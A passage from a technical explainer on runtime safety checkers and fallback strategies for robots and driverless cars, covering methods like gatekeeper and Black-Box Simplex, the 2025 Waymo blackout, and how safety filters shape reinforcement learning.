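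In a highway simulation, all three methods completed the trip, but only gatekeeper avoided unnecessary lane changes. Checking the candidates in parallel cut gatekeeper's average computing time in the hallway from 10.9 to 1.3 milliseconds, about the same as shielding's.

These figures are averages over only five trials per scenario, and one member of the team also helped to develop gatekeeper. Later switch times also require longer forecasts. In the hallway, gatekeeper checked plans with up to 10 seconds of normal driving followed by 12 seconds of backup, which required predicting the obstacle's position up to 22 seconds ahead. Predicting people's movements in a hospital corridor that far ahead would be much harder. Kim and colleagues add that a short search, or one that tries too few switch times, makes gatekeeper behave almost like shielding, and that all three methods depend on a good backup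 and an accurate model.

### Checking a backup that nobody has proven safe

Simplex requires a proven baseline controller. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes that requirement by checking the backup's output while the system runs.

At each step, the main controller proposes one command. The backup controller adds the commands it would give next, and a decision module checks the whole sequence. The module accepts the sequence only if the system would stay safe throughout, and also if it then repeated the last command forever. If the module accepts the sequence, the system carries out the first command and stores the rest. If the check fails or takes too long, the system uses the next command from the sequence it stored earlier.

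Suppose a neural network serves as the hospital robot's backup controller and proposes a sequence that brakes too gently. The decision module rejects it, and the robot uses the stored sequence, which brakes hard enough. The backup controller can therefore make mistakes without endangering the robot, as long as the decision module is correct and the robot starts with a safe sequence.

Rejecting everything would also be safe, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem that gives conditions under which the main controller always keeps control. Each of its commands must leave a safe way to continue, the backup controller must always find one, and the decision module must accept every safe sequence. Real components will rarely meet all three conditions, but engineers can use the theorem to work out why a system intervenes too often.

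In one simulation, 12 robots crossed a circle. The decision module rejected the proposed sequence ten times, but every robot reached the opposite side, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, just above the required minimum of 1.7. Another test used simulated F-16 aircraft whose backup commands came from neural networks designed for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, two passed within 175 feet of each other when the networks were used alone. Black-Box Simplex kept the aircraft at least 1,602 feet apart, above the required 1,500. With four aircraft, the networks alone kept them safely apart, by at least 5,342 feet, but forced wide detours. Black-Box Simplex allowed more direct routes and kept them at least 1,600 feet apart.

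With 15 simulated F-16s, the networks alone caused a collision, while Black-Box Simplex kept the aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart. That is only half a foot above the limit, which is enough when the checker's model matches the simulated aircraft exactly. In real flight, the checker would have to compute reachable sets to allow for wind and other sources of error. Mehmood and colleagues computed these sets for seven robots in about two milliseconds, but not for the F-16s.

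Speed could be a problem too. A laptop simulated each F-16 about 55 times faster than real time. If it simulated 15 of them one after another, it could simulate only about the next seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions.

### Attaching a backup to a policy learned from demonstrations

*Imitation learning* trains a robot to copy recorded demonstrations. The resulting policy may handle objects skilfully, but it has no built-in way to stop safely. Jung, Anthony and colleagues (2024) add one in *RAIL*.

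The policy proposes 32 actions, and the robot carries out the first 8 or 16 before planning again. The checker computes all the space the robot could pass through during those first actions. If this space is clear of obstacles, a conventional planner looks for a safe stopping movement that begins where those actions end. If the planner finds one, the robot carries out the actions and stores the stopping movement as its new backup. Otherwise, it follows the backup it already has. Once it has stopped, it can start again. The system does these calculations while the robot is carrying out the previous actions, so it has to predict where the robot will be when those actions finish.

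Jung and colleagues first tested RAIL in two simulated mazes, using a policy deliberately trained on demonstrations that included collisions. They then tested it on a simulated arm that had to pick up a can among other objects. For the arm, they tried both a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into a movement step by step, and ACT, which predicts a block of actions at once. The table shows how often the robot completed the task without violating any safety rule.

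| Task | Policy alone | With RAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 15% | 97% |
| Large maze | 15% | 95% |
| Can, diffusion policy | 58% | 68% |
| Can, ACT | 62% | 58% |

RAIL prevented every collision, but it did not always help the robot finish. The policies had learned to push other objects aside, and some could not complete the task when RAIL stopped them from doing so. With the diffusion policy, the arm also needed almost twice as many steps.

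The researchers then compared eight versions of each policy. RAIL raised safe success by an average of 9.25 percentage points for diffusion policies that carried out 8 actions at a time, but by 2.25 points for those that carried out 16. For ACT, it raised safe success by an average of 2 points with 8 actions and lowered it by an average of 7.2 with 16. Longer blocks may be harder to approve because the checker rejects a whole block if any action in it is unsafe.

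A physical robot arm using RAIL also moved an object safely among wine glasses and stacked blocks, though the paper gives no success rate for this test. Planning took about 0.42 seconds each time, and the researchers assumed the obstacles would not move. The checker received object positions directly, so these tests show little about how RAIL would perform if it had to recognise obstacles from ordinary camera images. Kim and colleagues point to a 2026 system that applies shielding to a diffusion-based planner, so work on this combination has continued.

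### A valid plan at the start

All these methods keep a valid plan once they have one, but the system needs a valid plan to start with. A robot standing on free floor can stay where it is. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so in the F-16 tests the first stored plan was to fly in clockwise circles.

A safe fallback is harder to guarantee with several aircraft. In *Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (Vielmetti, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025), the aircraft prepare their first plans in turn, each avoiding the plans already made. If any aircraft cannot find a valid plan, the method cannot start.

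A disturbance can also make a plan unusable while the system is carrying it out. If someone shoves the hospital robot sideways, its committed plan no longer begins where the robot is. The robot may find a new plan, but the proof no longer guarantees that one exists.

### A correct model and accurate sensing

The hospital robot's first plan was to drive 3 m and brake over the next 2 m. It needs 4 m to stop on the wet floor, so it would still be moving at 1.4 m/s when it reached the end of the free floor.

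If the designers assumed a wet floor everywhere, the robot could drive for only half a second before braking when it had 5 m of free floor. Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou (2025) offer a less cautious approach in *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*. Their system starts with a safe plan for the worst case and looks for safe ways to learn more. If the hospital robot braked briefly at 0.8 m/s² without skidding, this would show that it could stop in 2.5 m, so it could drive for 1.25 seconds before braking.

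One example is a drone facing an unknown amount of air resistance. The system surrounds each planned path with a *tube* containing every state the drone could be in, given the possible range of air resistance and other disturbances. The fallback is a cautious plan whose tube is safe all the way to the goal. The drone may leave this plan to gather information only if the detour has a safe tube, rejoins the cautious plan and keeps the mission within a cost limit. The information narrows the range of possible air resistance, so the next plan can be less cautious.

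In one simulation, this reduced the uncertainty about air resistance by 88%, and the mission cost was 17.5% lower than with the cautious plan alone. In another, with two unknown values, the mission cost fell by 18.7%. The uncertainty fell by 89% for one value but by only 34% for the other, because many informative detours were unsafe in a narrow corridor.

The guarantee assumes that the drone always knows its exact state and stays within the tube. It also treats the unknown values as constant, which may be reasonable for air resistance but not for friction on a hospital floor with wet patches.

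### Free space that stays free

When the robot keeps its old plan, it relies on an earlier safety check. The proof therefore requires that the space the checker counted as safe stay safe until the robot no longer needs it to complete the plan.

Suppose the robot has followed its first plan for one second. It is at the 2 m mark and is due to start braking at the 3 m mark. If a bed rolls out of a side room at 4.5 m, the old plan is no longer safe, but gatekeeper can find a new one because braking at once would stop the robot at 4 m.

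If the bed appears at 3.5 m instead, no safe plan exists. Under the usual rule, the robot keeps its old plan, drives on for half a second and hits the bed at 1.7 m/s. Braking at once would reduce the impact speed to 1 m/s. The usual rule works well as long as the old plan is safe, but designers need a different rule for when it isn't.

They can prevent some of these cases by counting floor as free only if nothing could enter it before the plan ends. The robot's first plan lasts 3.5 seconds, and a bed moving at 1.5 m/s travels 5.25 m in that time, so the checker could count the full 5 m as free only if any bed in the corridor ahead were more than 10.25 m away. It would also have to account for anything that could enter through side doors.

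Robots can know each other's movements more precisely, because they can share their committed plans. In Vielmetti and colleagues' method, each aircraft checks its candidate plans against the committed plans of all the others and must keep a minimum distance from them at all times. The aircraft also have to update their plans one at a time. If two hospital robots planned at the same moment, each could see from the other's old plan that a junction would be free, and both could commit to crossing it.

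As in the earlier formation test, the followers' fallback was to join the leader's path, but they now had to leave enough room between them. Gatekeeper avoided collisions in all 100 simulated flights with a leader and two followers among randomly placed obstacles. A model predictive controller avoided collisions in 68% of flights and a barrier controller in 22%. However, followers using gatekeeper strayed about 46% further from their positions on average than those using the predictive controller.

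Three small quadcopters also flew single file through a narrow gate in all five attempts, but they followed plans computed beforehand. The test shows that real aircraft can fly such plans, but it did not check whether they can make and share them in flight. The proof assumes that messages arrive without delay and that planning takes almost no time. If a message about a new plan arrived late, another aircraft could approve a path that crossed the newly planned one.

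### A backup set that really is safe

The proof assumes that the system can stay in the backup set forever. In the formation flights, the backup set was the leader's path, which has an end. An aircraft that cannot hover is safe there only until it reaches that end, unless the path finishes with a maneuver it can repeat, such as a circle. The theorem of Vielmetti and colleagues guarantees safety for all later time, but their backup controller copies the leader's commands, which end when the path does.

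Similarly, if the hospital robot's designers count all free floor as a safe place to stand, the robot can follow its committed plan exactly and still block a fire door.

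## What should the system do when stopping is not safe?

A stationary robot can do harm by blocking a fire door, and one that stops in the path of a rolling bed gets hit. When both of Mosaic's planners fail, its car brakes without a check and may stop somewhere dangerous.

If the checker has refused every goal and stopping would do harm, the best response depends on why nothing passed.

| Why no goal passes | Example in the hospital | What could help |
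|---|---|---|
| A real dead end | A runaway bed is too close to avoid | Making the collision milder |
| An over-cautious checker | People fill the corridor but would step aside | A better model of how people respond |
| Conflicting rules | The robot must stop for a person, but not near a door | Breaking the less important rule |
| Lost sensing or communication | The lidar fails, or the robot cannot contact its operator | A fallback that needs neither |

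The robot may not know which cause it faces, because all four can produce the same series of refusals.

### When a collision is inevitable

Fraichard and Asama gave one kind of dead end its name and formal definition in *Inevitable collision states* (2004). A robot is in an inevitable collision state if it will eventually hit an obstacle whatever it does from now on. In symbols, a state s is one of these if

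for every control sequence u, there is a time t ≥ 0 at which x(t, s, u) is a collision,

where x(t, s, u) is the state the robot reaches at time t if it starts in s and follows u. The definition takes into account how both the robot and the obstacles move.

A textbook section, *The region of inevitable collision*, describes a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h, two metres from a large wall. The vehicle would need 48 m to stop, even braking at 8 m/s². At low speeds the region is hardly larger than the obstacle, but it grows quickly as speed increases.

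A robot at rest can also be in an inevitable collision state. Suppose a bed rolls towards the stationary robot at 1.5 m/s in a corridor too narrow for the two to pass. If the robot reverses with an acceleration of 1 m/s², it matches the bed's speed after 1.5 seconds, by which time the gap between them has shrunk by 1.125 m. If the bed starts less than 1.125 m away, they collide. If it starts 2 m away, the robot can escape by reversing but will be hit if it stays where it is.

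Even when the collision is inevitable, standing still may be the wrong choice. With the bed 80 cm away, reversing lowers the impact speed from 1.5 m/s to 0.8 m/s.

The definition also has no time limit, so if the corridor behind the robot ends in a wall and nothing ever stops the bed, a collision counts as inevitable even when the bed is 50 m away. In practice someone would probably catch the bed, so a checker needs sensible assumptions about what obstacles will do, or it will judge collisions inevitable too often.

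A robot that sees only part of its surroundings cannot generally guarantee that it will never be in a collision, since something outside its view may run into it. Thierry Fraichard and Sara Bouraine of the French research institute INRIA therefore settled for a weaker guarantee, *passive motion safety*: if a collision is inevitable, the robot will be at rest when it happens. This prevents the robot from driving into anyone, but it doesn't protect a patient on the runaway bed, who would be better off if the robot reversed.

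### The frozen robot problem

Suppose a person is walking towards the robot down the middle of a corridor 2.4 m wide and could drift sideways at up to 0.3 m/s. After four seconds, the person could be anywhere across the corridor. A checker that allows for every possible position will reject any plan to pass the person later than that, even though people routinely pass each other in corridors.

Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. In complex enough surroundings, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, so the robot stands still or makes unnecessary manoeuvres, even though a usable path typically exists.

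Earlier researchers had tried to solve the problem by predicting each person's movements more precisely. Trautman and Krause argued that this does not address the main cause. If two people walk side by side towards a robot 60 cm wide, with a gap of 50 cm between them, even a perfect forecast of their present courses leaves the robot no room. The people would probably move apart, but a planner that treats their paths as independent of the robot's cannot account for this.

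Their method predicts all the paths together. It starts with a separate probability for each person's path and for the robot's, and multiplies these by a factor for every pair at every moment. In the version that Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, later tested, the factor is

1 − α exp(−d / 2h²),

where d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin and α sets how strongly it counts. With α = 1 and h = 0.5, the factor is 0 when two paths touch, 0.63 when they are half a metre apart and 0.98 at two metres. Combinations of paths in which everyone makes some room therefore become the most probable, and the robot follows its own part of the best combination.

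In the test, the robot had to cross six metres of a university cafeteria among lunchtime customers. About 800 attempts over three months produced 488 completed runs. At densities near one person per square metre, an extended version of the method, which allowed for people having several possible destinations, performed about as well as a human driving the robot by remote control. A planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A third planner, which only reacted to nearby obstacles, failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

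An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot throughout, which probably affected how people behaved. The robot's appearance also mattered, because people can only make room for a robot they have noticed. Customers hardly noticed the first version in denser crowds, so the researchers gave it roughly the shape of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

That is a good reason to let the goal selector expect cooperation, but the checker should rely on it cautiously, since a nurse reading a chart may not step aside. In *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, Althoff, Althoff and colleagues note that in crowds, so many states count as inevitable collisions that the robot stops too often. Their checker instead estimates the probability of a collision, allows for people reacting to the robot, and accepts some risk. These risks add up, so a robot that accepts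 a 0.1% chance of contact at each of 200 encounters a day will touch someone about once every five days.

The more recent *CoCoNav* (2026) sets its safety bounds from the measured errors of its pedestrian forecasts instead of assuming how uncertain they are. It applies these bounds in a separate certification step rather than as strict constraints inside the controller, so the controller can still produce candidates when the bounds are wide. If no candidate passes, the robot still needs a fallback.

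### A ladder of four fallbacks

Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, set out what a robot should do in that situation. In their system, learned and conventional planners propose 8 or 16 short action sequences, a world model ranks them, and a checker with no learned parts removes any that break its constraints. If none is left, the robot works through a *fallback ladder*:

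1. Stop, using a braking manoeuvre verified in advance.
2. Recover, by reversing to the most recent state in which at least one proposal was acceptable.
3. Replan, with more proposals, a shorter planning horizon and more variety.
4. Escalate, by asking a person to take over by remote control and recording what happened.

The robot is supposed to go down the list until a step succeeds. Under a literal reading, the robot would never get past the first step, because the design assumes that a safe stop is always available. The later steps make sense only if "succeeds" means that the robot can continue its task.

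Zhong and colleagues argue that researchers should report how often a robot uses its fallback as well as how often it collides, since a robot that stops constantly is safe but useless. Their simulations of a robot arm on ten long tasks, with 600 episodes for each version of the system, support this argument.

| Version | Success | Collisions | Stuck | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 54% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
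| Ranking, no checker | 59% | 9% | 10% | 0% |
| Checker, no ranking | 55% | 4% | 17% | 11% |
| Random choice, with checker | 31% | 7% | 22% | 12% |
| Ranking and checker | 62% | 3% | 9% | 8% |

Choosing at random among the proposals that passed the checker led to fewer collisions than ranking proposals without a checker. However, the random version failed more than two-thirds of its tasks and got stuck in over a fifth of them. Adding the checker to the policy cut collisions from 18% to 4%, but the arm got stuck more often.

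These results provide little evidence about the ladder itself. Zhong and colleagues call for separate figures for each step but give only one overall fallback rate, so readers cannot tell whether reversing helped or how often the robot had to ask for a person. They did not compare the ladder with a simpler fallback or try it on a physical robot. An arm over a table can nearly always stop without harming anyone, so the simulation did not test cases where stopping is dangerous.

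Fewer steps of the ladder are available when equipment fails. If the hospital robot loses its lidar, it cannot see what is behind it and the checker has no current data for judging a new plan, which rules out the second and third steps. If the robot has also lost its radio connection, it cannot ask a person and can only stop. Braking at once is probably its best option, because it saw the next two metres of floor recently and driving on would make it rely on older observations.

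### Stop, go back or search again

Stopping first needs only working brakes, engineers can verify it in advance, and people nearby can easily predict what the robot will do. It also gives the system more time to find a goal, because the two-second limit no longer applies once the robot is at rest, unless something is moving towards it or it is blocking something important.

Going back is attractive because it returns the robot to a place where it recently had an acceptable option. If it has stopped beside a fire door, reversing three metres to the junction clears the exit and makes the other corridors available again. But a nurse may have been following the robot, so the checker has to examine the reverse manoeuvre like any other plan. Some actions cannot be undone, such as knocking over a drip stand, and a car on a motorway cannot reverse at all. If the selector receives the same information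 at the junction as before, it may also choose the same corridor again, so the system has to remember which goal led to the unsafe stop.

Searching again works well when the first search was too short. With five more seconds, the selector may find the free left corridor it missed. But if no safe goal exists, more tries only raise the chance of a false acceptance. Asking the selector for more varied goals may make this worse, because unusual proposals can differ from those the designers used to measure the checker's error rate.

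A stationary robot can reduce this risk by searching only for slow plans. At 0.5 m/s it needs 12.5 cm to stop, so more waypoints are safe and a mistaken approval does less damage.

### Breaking the least important rule

More searching cannot help when the rules conflict. They can conflict when someone steps in front of the hospital robot in a corridor lined with doors.

*Minimum-violation planning* deals with this by ranking the rules in advance. If no plan satisfies them all, the planner chooses the one that does least damage to the most important rules. It gives each plan a list of violations,

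(v₁, v₂, …, vₙ),

with the most important rule first, and compares the lists in the way a dictionary orders words. The plan with the smallest v₁ wins. Only if two plans tie on v₁ does the planner compare v₂, and so on.

Suppose the robot's rules, in order, are to touch nobody, to stay 50 cm away from people, not to stop within a metre of a door, and to arrive on time. Someone steps out in front of it just as it passes a door. It has three options, none of which involves touching anyone:

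| Option | Too close to the person by | Too close to the door by | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at once | 0 cm | 70 cm | 20 s |
| Brake later, clear of the door | 30 cm | 0 cm | 20 s |
| Steer round the person | 35 cm | 0 cm | 0 s |

The planner chooses to brake at once because no other option satisfies the second rule. The robot stops too close to the door but leaves the person enough space.

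Ranking the rules prevents several small advantages from outweighing an important rule, which can happen with the simpler method of adding up weighted violations. If each centimetre too close to a person adds 2 penalty points, and each centimetre too close to a door and each second of delay adds 1, then braking at once totals 90 points, braking later 80 and steering round the person 70. The robot would squeeze past the person to save time, even though the rule about people has the highest weight.

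Under strict ranking, the robot would block a fire door during a fire to avoid coming one centimetre too close to somebody. Designers can reduce this problem by ignoring very small violations, or by giving fire doors their own, higher-ranked rule. They also need a checker that measures how badly a plan breaks each rule, not just whether it does. Someone also has to decide the order of the rules, and the hospital should have as much say in that as its engineers.

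The method can also help in a real dead end. If v₁ is the speed at which the robot hits something, the planner will choose to reverse away from the runaway bed, because 0.8 m/s is less than 1.5 m/s. But the method is risky when the search has merely run out of time, because the robot might break a rule even though an acceptable plan existed. Where stopping does no immediate harm, it may therefore be best to stop and search again first. The ladder of Zhong and colleagues has no step for breaking rules, so if its constraints conflict, the robot must eventually ask a person.

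### Why asking a person works until everyone asks

A person can recognise that visitors filling the corridor will move if the robot waits, or that a door marked as a fire exit is no longer in use. Asking a person takes little of their time as long as requests are rare and do not all arrive at once.

Suppose N cars share c remote assistants, each answer takes s minutes, and each car drives for an average of T minutes before it needs help again. When all the assistants are busy, they give c/s answers a minute between them, so each car gets one every Ns/c minutes. Subtracting the time spent driving and being helped leaves the average wait:

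W = Ns/c − s − T.

With 1,000 cars, 20 assistants and half a minute for each answer, roughly eight assistants are busy at any time if each car asks about once an hour, and the cars hardly wait. If each car starts asking six times as often, after every ten minutes of driving, the assistants can answer each car only once every 25 minutes. The average wait is then 25 − 0.5 − 10 = 14.5 minutes, and about 600 of the 1,000 cars are standing still at any moment. The company would need at least 48 assistants to keep up.

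Real queues can be worse than this formula predicts. A stationary car may block others, which then need help too. A human assistant's answer may also fail to solve the problem. If the assistant can only suggest a route, the car's own checker may reject it, so asking for help does not protect against an over-cautious checker. If the assistant can overrule the checker, the system loses the checker's protection whenever the assistant is mistaken.

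### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo had about 1,000 driverless taxis there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*. Many stopped at junctions with their hazard lights flashing. The incident shows what can happen when a whole fleet needs its fallback at once. Waymo has not published its internal architecture, so the incident is not a test of a separate selector and checker.

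Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. On the day of the outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. The resulting surge in confirmation requests created a backlog that delayed some answers and added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

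City officials described the consequences at a hearing on 2 March 2026. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that Waymo's data showed nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports this as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but some cars must have stopped more than once if Axios is right about the fleet's size. Staff had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

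Emergency dispatchers trying to clear the streets called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and in one case staff spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

Experts suggested other explanations in the three days between the blackout and Waymo's own account. Several told Axios that they suspected a loss of mobile phone service, which would have cut the cars off from their assistants. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, who writes on the law of automated driving, suggested that the cars might have rejected the assistants' suggestions, or that Waymo might have managed its queue badly, for instance by not giving priority to cars that were blocking others. Waymo's account supports an overloaded queue but does not rule out the other explanations. At the hearing, the company declined to give the ratio of assistants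 to cars or to say how long the stopped cars had obstructed traffic, so outsiders cannot work out how overloaded the queue was.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that the failure seemed to be in fleet management, not the cars' software, and that Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the trouble began. The timing supports him. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that the company was still telling journalists at 4 p.m. that its cars were running. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine, and the service paused at 6 p.m.

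Waymo has since changed the system so that it can notify the whole fleet of a regional outage. Its director of product management told the hearing that cars can then cross dark junctions without contacting remote assistance. In terms of the queue, this makes T longer instead of adding assistants. The company is also, in effect, dropping a less important rule in an emergency, and it makes that decision once for every car. A car with a good reason to ask for help may now cross without a remote assistant checking its decision. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging, but Waymo does not say how many of them a person confirmed.

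The change deals with dark traffic lights, but the next emergency may be different. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman also argue that companies should need further permits as their fleets grow, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. A larger fleet can overload its assistants even if each car requests help no more often than before, since W rises with N unless c rises too.

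### Where a car may stop

In automated driving, the *minimal risk condition* is the stable stopped state that a vehicle should reach when it cannot continue its trip. The term comes from SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation. At level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system signals, but a level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition without that help.

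Smith has argued for years that the definition needs a minimum standard. Without one, a car that halts in the middle of a junction could count as having reached a minimal risk condition simply because it has stopped. In his view, a car belongs at level 4 if it keeps driving safely or reaches a proper minimal risk condition while it waits for remote assistance. If it just pauses in a live traffic lane in a way that a human driver would not, it is arguably only level 3, because it depends on a person to get it out of trouble.

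Smith's argument is persuasive for the blackout, when other drivers were getting through the same junctions. He later added Waymo's explanation to his post, but in it the company does not address how its cars should be classified. Waymo describes the requests as confirmation checks, which implies that the cars could usually have managed without them.

A strict floor could also do harm. A car whose sensors have failed may be safer staying in its lane than crossing two others to reach the kerb. A car that has just hit someone should not move while someone might be underneath. According to Insurance Journal, regulators revoked the permit of another company, Cruise, after one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian in 2023. A workable floor would therefore have to depend on what the car can still do safely. It might forbid stopping in a live lane only when the car can reach a better place without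 greater risk.

In a design with a safety checker, such a floor means removing bad stopping places from the backup set, such as the doorway where the hospital robot must not stop. The checker must then refuse any plan to enter a junction unless the car can also get out of it. This prevents some problems, but the car will wait at the edge of junctions more often, and during a blackout a row of waiting cars can also block the road.

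### Floods

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove into the water, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Another empty Waymo had become stranded in floodwater in the city earlier that month. Nobody was injured in either incident.

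Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles that, on faster roads, "may slow but not stop" when they detect water that may be too deep to cross, according to recall documents from the US road safety regulator quoted in ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026). The danger here came from driving on, whereas the cars in San Francisco had caused harm by stopping. Slowing down only meant entering the flood at a lower speed, though it is often a sensible compromise when a car is unsure. Stopping on a fast road is also risky, since another vehicle may hit the car from behind.

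Transport Topics reports that, until it had a permanent remedy, Waymo limited its cars' access to faster roads where flash floods might occur. The restriction keeps cars away from places where neither stopping nor driving on is safe, but it works only if Waymo knows in advance where those places are.

The problem recurred in San Francisco in November. On the 17th, KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported that the state had ordered Waymo off freeways. Waymo linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. The next day, a storm flooded city streets, and several robotaxis that could not get through caused traffic jams, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

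The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that this time Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before it paused the service at about 11 a.m. One car still blocked a flooded junction, and another broke down elsewhere in the city. A smaller fleet limits how many cars can get stuck and how many requests reach the assistants at once. But a car already at the edge of the water still has to stop in the lane, turn round or drive on.

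## How does the checker change what the selector learns?

A selector trained by trial and reward learns from what happens after each proposal, which the safety checker can change. If the hospital robot's selector proposes the straight corridor and the checker sends the robot left instead, the robot still reaches the laboratory and the selector still receives its reward. The selector may then learn to propose the left corridor, or it may learn to keep proposing the straight one because that proposal was rewarded.

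Most experiments on this question check single actions, such as one steering or thrust command, but a refused goal raises the same problem.

### Adding the checker before or after training

If engineers train the selector alone and attach the checker afterwards, the selector makes all its early mistakes without protection. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomous Driving using Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to drive on a simulated two-lane highway. Without a checker, about 14.5% of training epochs ended in a collision, and 3.46% of trials still did after training converged. When they added a supervisor that predicted other drivers' lane changes and replaced unsafe actions, there were no collisions in training. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a grid world with lava. The agent trained without a checker reached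 a reasonable reward but broke the safety rule throughout training, so a good reward is poor evidence of safety.

Adding a checker late also makes the selector's knowledge out of date. Suppose the hospital robot's selector learned in an empty building that the straight corridor is quickest. With a bed in the way and a checker that brakes after every refusal, that corridor is now the slowest choice, but the selector's estimates still rank it as the quickest. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that relearning on the job may take many episodes. Its method instead retrains the selector in simulation, using a model of the surroundings and the checker. But when other things in the environment move, the model cannot fully capture how the agent and the checker will interact.

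Training with the checker avoids this mismatch and can help the learner explore. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a controller learns both which command to give and how long to wait before the next one. Without the checker, the trained controller took 1.27 to 1.84 times as many control steps per episode, even though its reward still encouraged stability. The checker apparently made long waits practical to learn.

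### Which goal gets the credit?

If the selector proposes goal A and the checker substitutes goal B, the training program has to decide which of them earned the reward. Suppose the hospital robot is making the last decision of its trip. The selector keeps a score for each corridor, which estimates the reward for proposing it, and proposes the corridor with the highest score. The straight corridor has a score of 6 and the left corridor 3. The selector proposes straight, the checker substitutes left, and the robot reaches the laboratory for a reward of 4. The program then updates a score with the rule

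new score = old score + 0.5 × (recorded reward − old score).

The table shows the result under four recording rules, with a penalty of 10 for a refused proposal where the rule includes one.

| Rule | Record | Straight | Left | Next proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record A | Straight earned 4 | 5 | 3 | Straight |
| Record B | Left earned 4 | 6 | 3.5 | Straight |
| Record A with a penalty | Straight earned −6 | 0 | 3 | Left |
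| Do both | Straight earned −6, left earned 4 | 0 | 3.5 | Left |

If the program always records A, the score for straight settles at 4. That is the correct value of proposing straight, as long as the checker sends the robot left. If the selector occasionally tries left, the score for left will also reach 4, and the selector will learn no preference between them.

Recording B leaves the score for straight at 6 indefinitely, although it seems more accurate because the robot did go left. The robot never drives down the straight corridor, so the program never records anything that could lower the score, and the selector keeps proposing straight.

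The penalty solves this problem, but designers must choose its size. If it is too large, a neural-network selector may learn to avoid every goal that resembles the refused one, including the same waypoint at a safe 1.4 m/s. The penalty also teaches the selector to avoid safe goals that the checker wrongly refuses.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) claims to prove that a policy can train behind a checker without any information about it and, in the long run, perform as well as one trained to account for the safety constraints. This is plausible because, in the example, the robot earns 4 with the checker in place, whichever corridor the selector proposes. The result applies to the selector and checker together, so it does not show that the selector would be safe alone. It also describes the limit of long training, and the recording rule can still matter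 a great deal before then.

Whether to record A or B also depends on the learning algorithm. *On-policy* algorithms assume that every recorded choice came from the current policy, while *off-policy* algorithms can also learn from choices made by something else. Recording B breaks the on-policy assumption because B came from the checker, so *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) requires on-policy algorithms to record A. With masking over a finite list, the selector can only propose goals that pass the check, so A and B are always the same.

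### The 2022 benchmark

In their comparison of masking, replacement and projection, Krasowski and colleagues also tested all four rules on a simulated pendulum and drone. The drone could move only in a vertical plane and had to hover at a fixed point despite random disturbances. They trained each of the five learning algorithms ten times per configuration.

The table gives the drone's results after training, averaged here over the five algorithms. Rewards closer to zero are better, and the intervention rate is the share of steps on which the checker changed the action. For replacement, the checker drew a random safe action.

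| Rule | Replacement: reward | Replacement: interventions | Projection: reward | Projection: interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record A | −0.18 | 8% | −0.24 | 37% |
| Record B | −0.25 | 36% | −0.27 | 44% |
| Record A with a penalty | −0.16 | 6% | −0.21 | 24% |
| Do both | −0.24 | 17% | −0.24 | 30% |

Recording A with a penalty gave the best reward and the fewest interventions for both methods. Krasowski and colleagues recommend this combination where possible, and found that a constant penalty was enough. They also concluded that recording B helped projection, but these averages show no benefit.

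Most of the harm from recording B occurred with PPO, the only on-policy algorithm tested. With replacement, the checker intervened on 82% and 86% of steps in the two versions of PPO when the program recorded B, compared with 0% and 10% when it recorded A with a penalty. With SAC, an off-policy algorithm, the rate was 5% under every rule.

Masking always recorded A, and its results varied widely. It was the best of the checked versions with the TD3 algorithm, at −0.16, but among the worst with the continuous version of PPO, at −0.43. Its intervention rate measures the size of the safe range instead of counting changed actions, so it isn't comparable with the other methods' rates.

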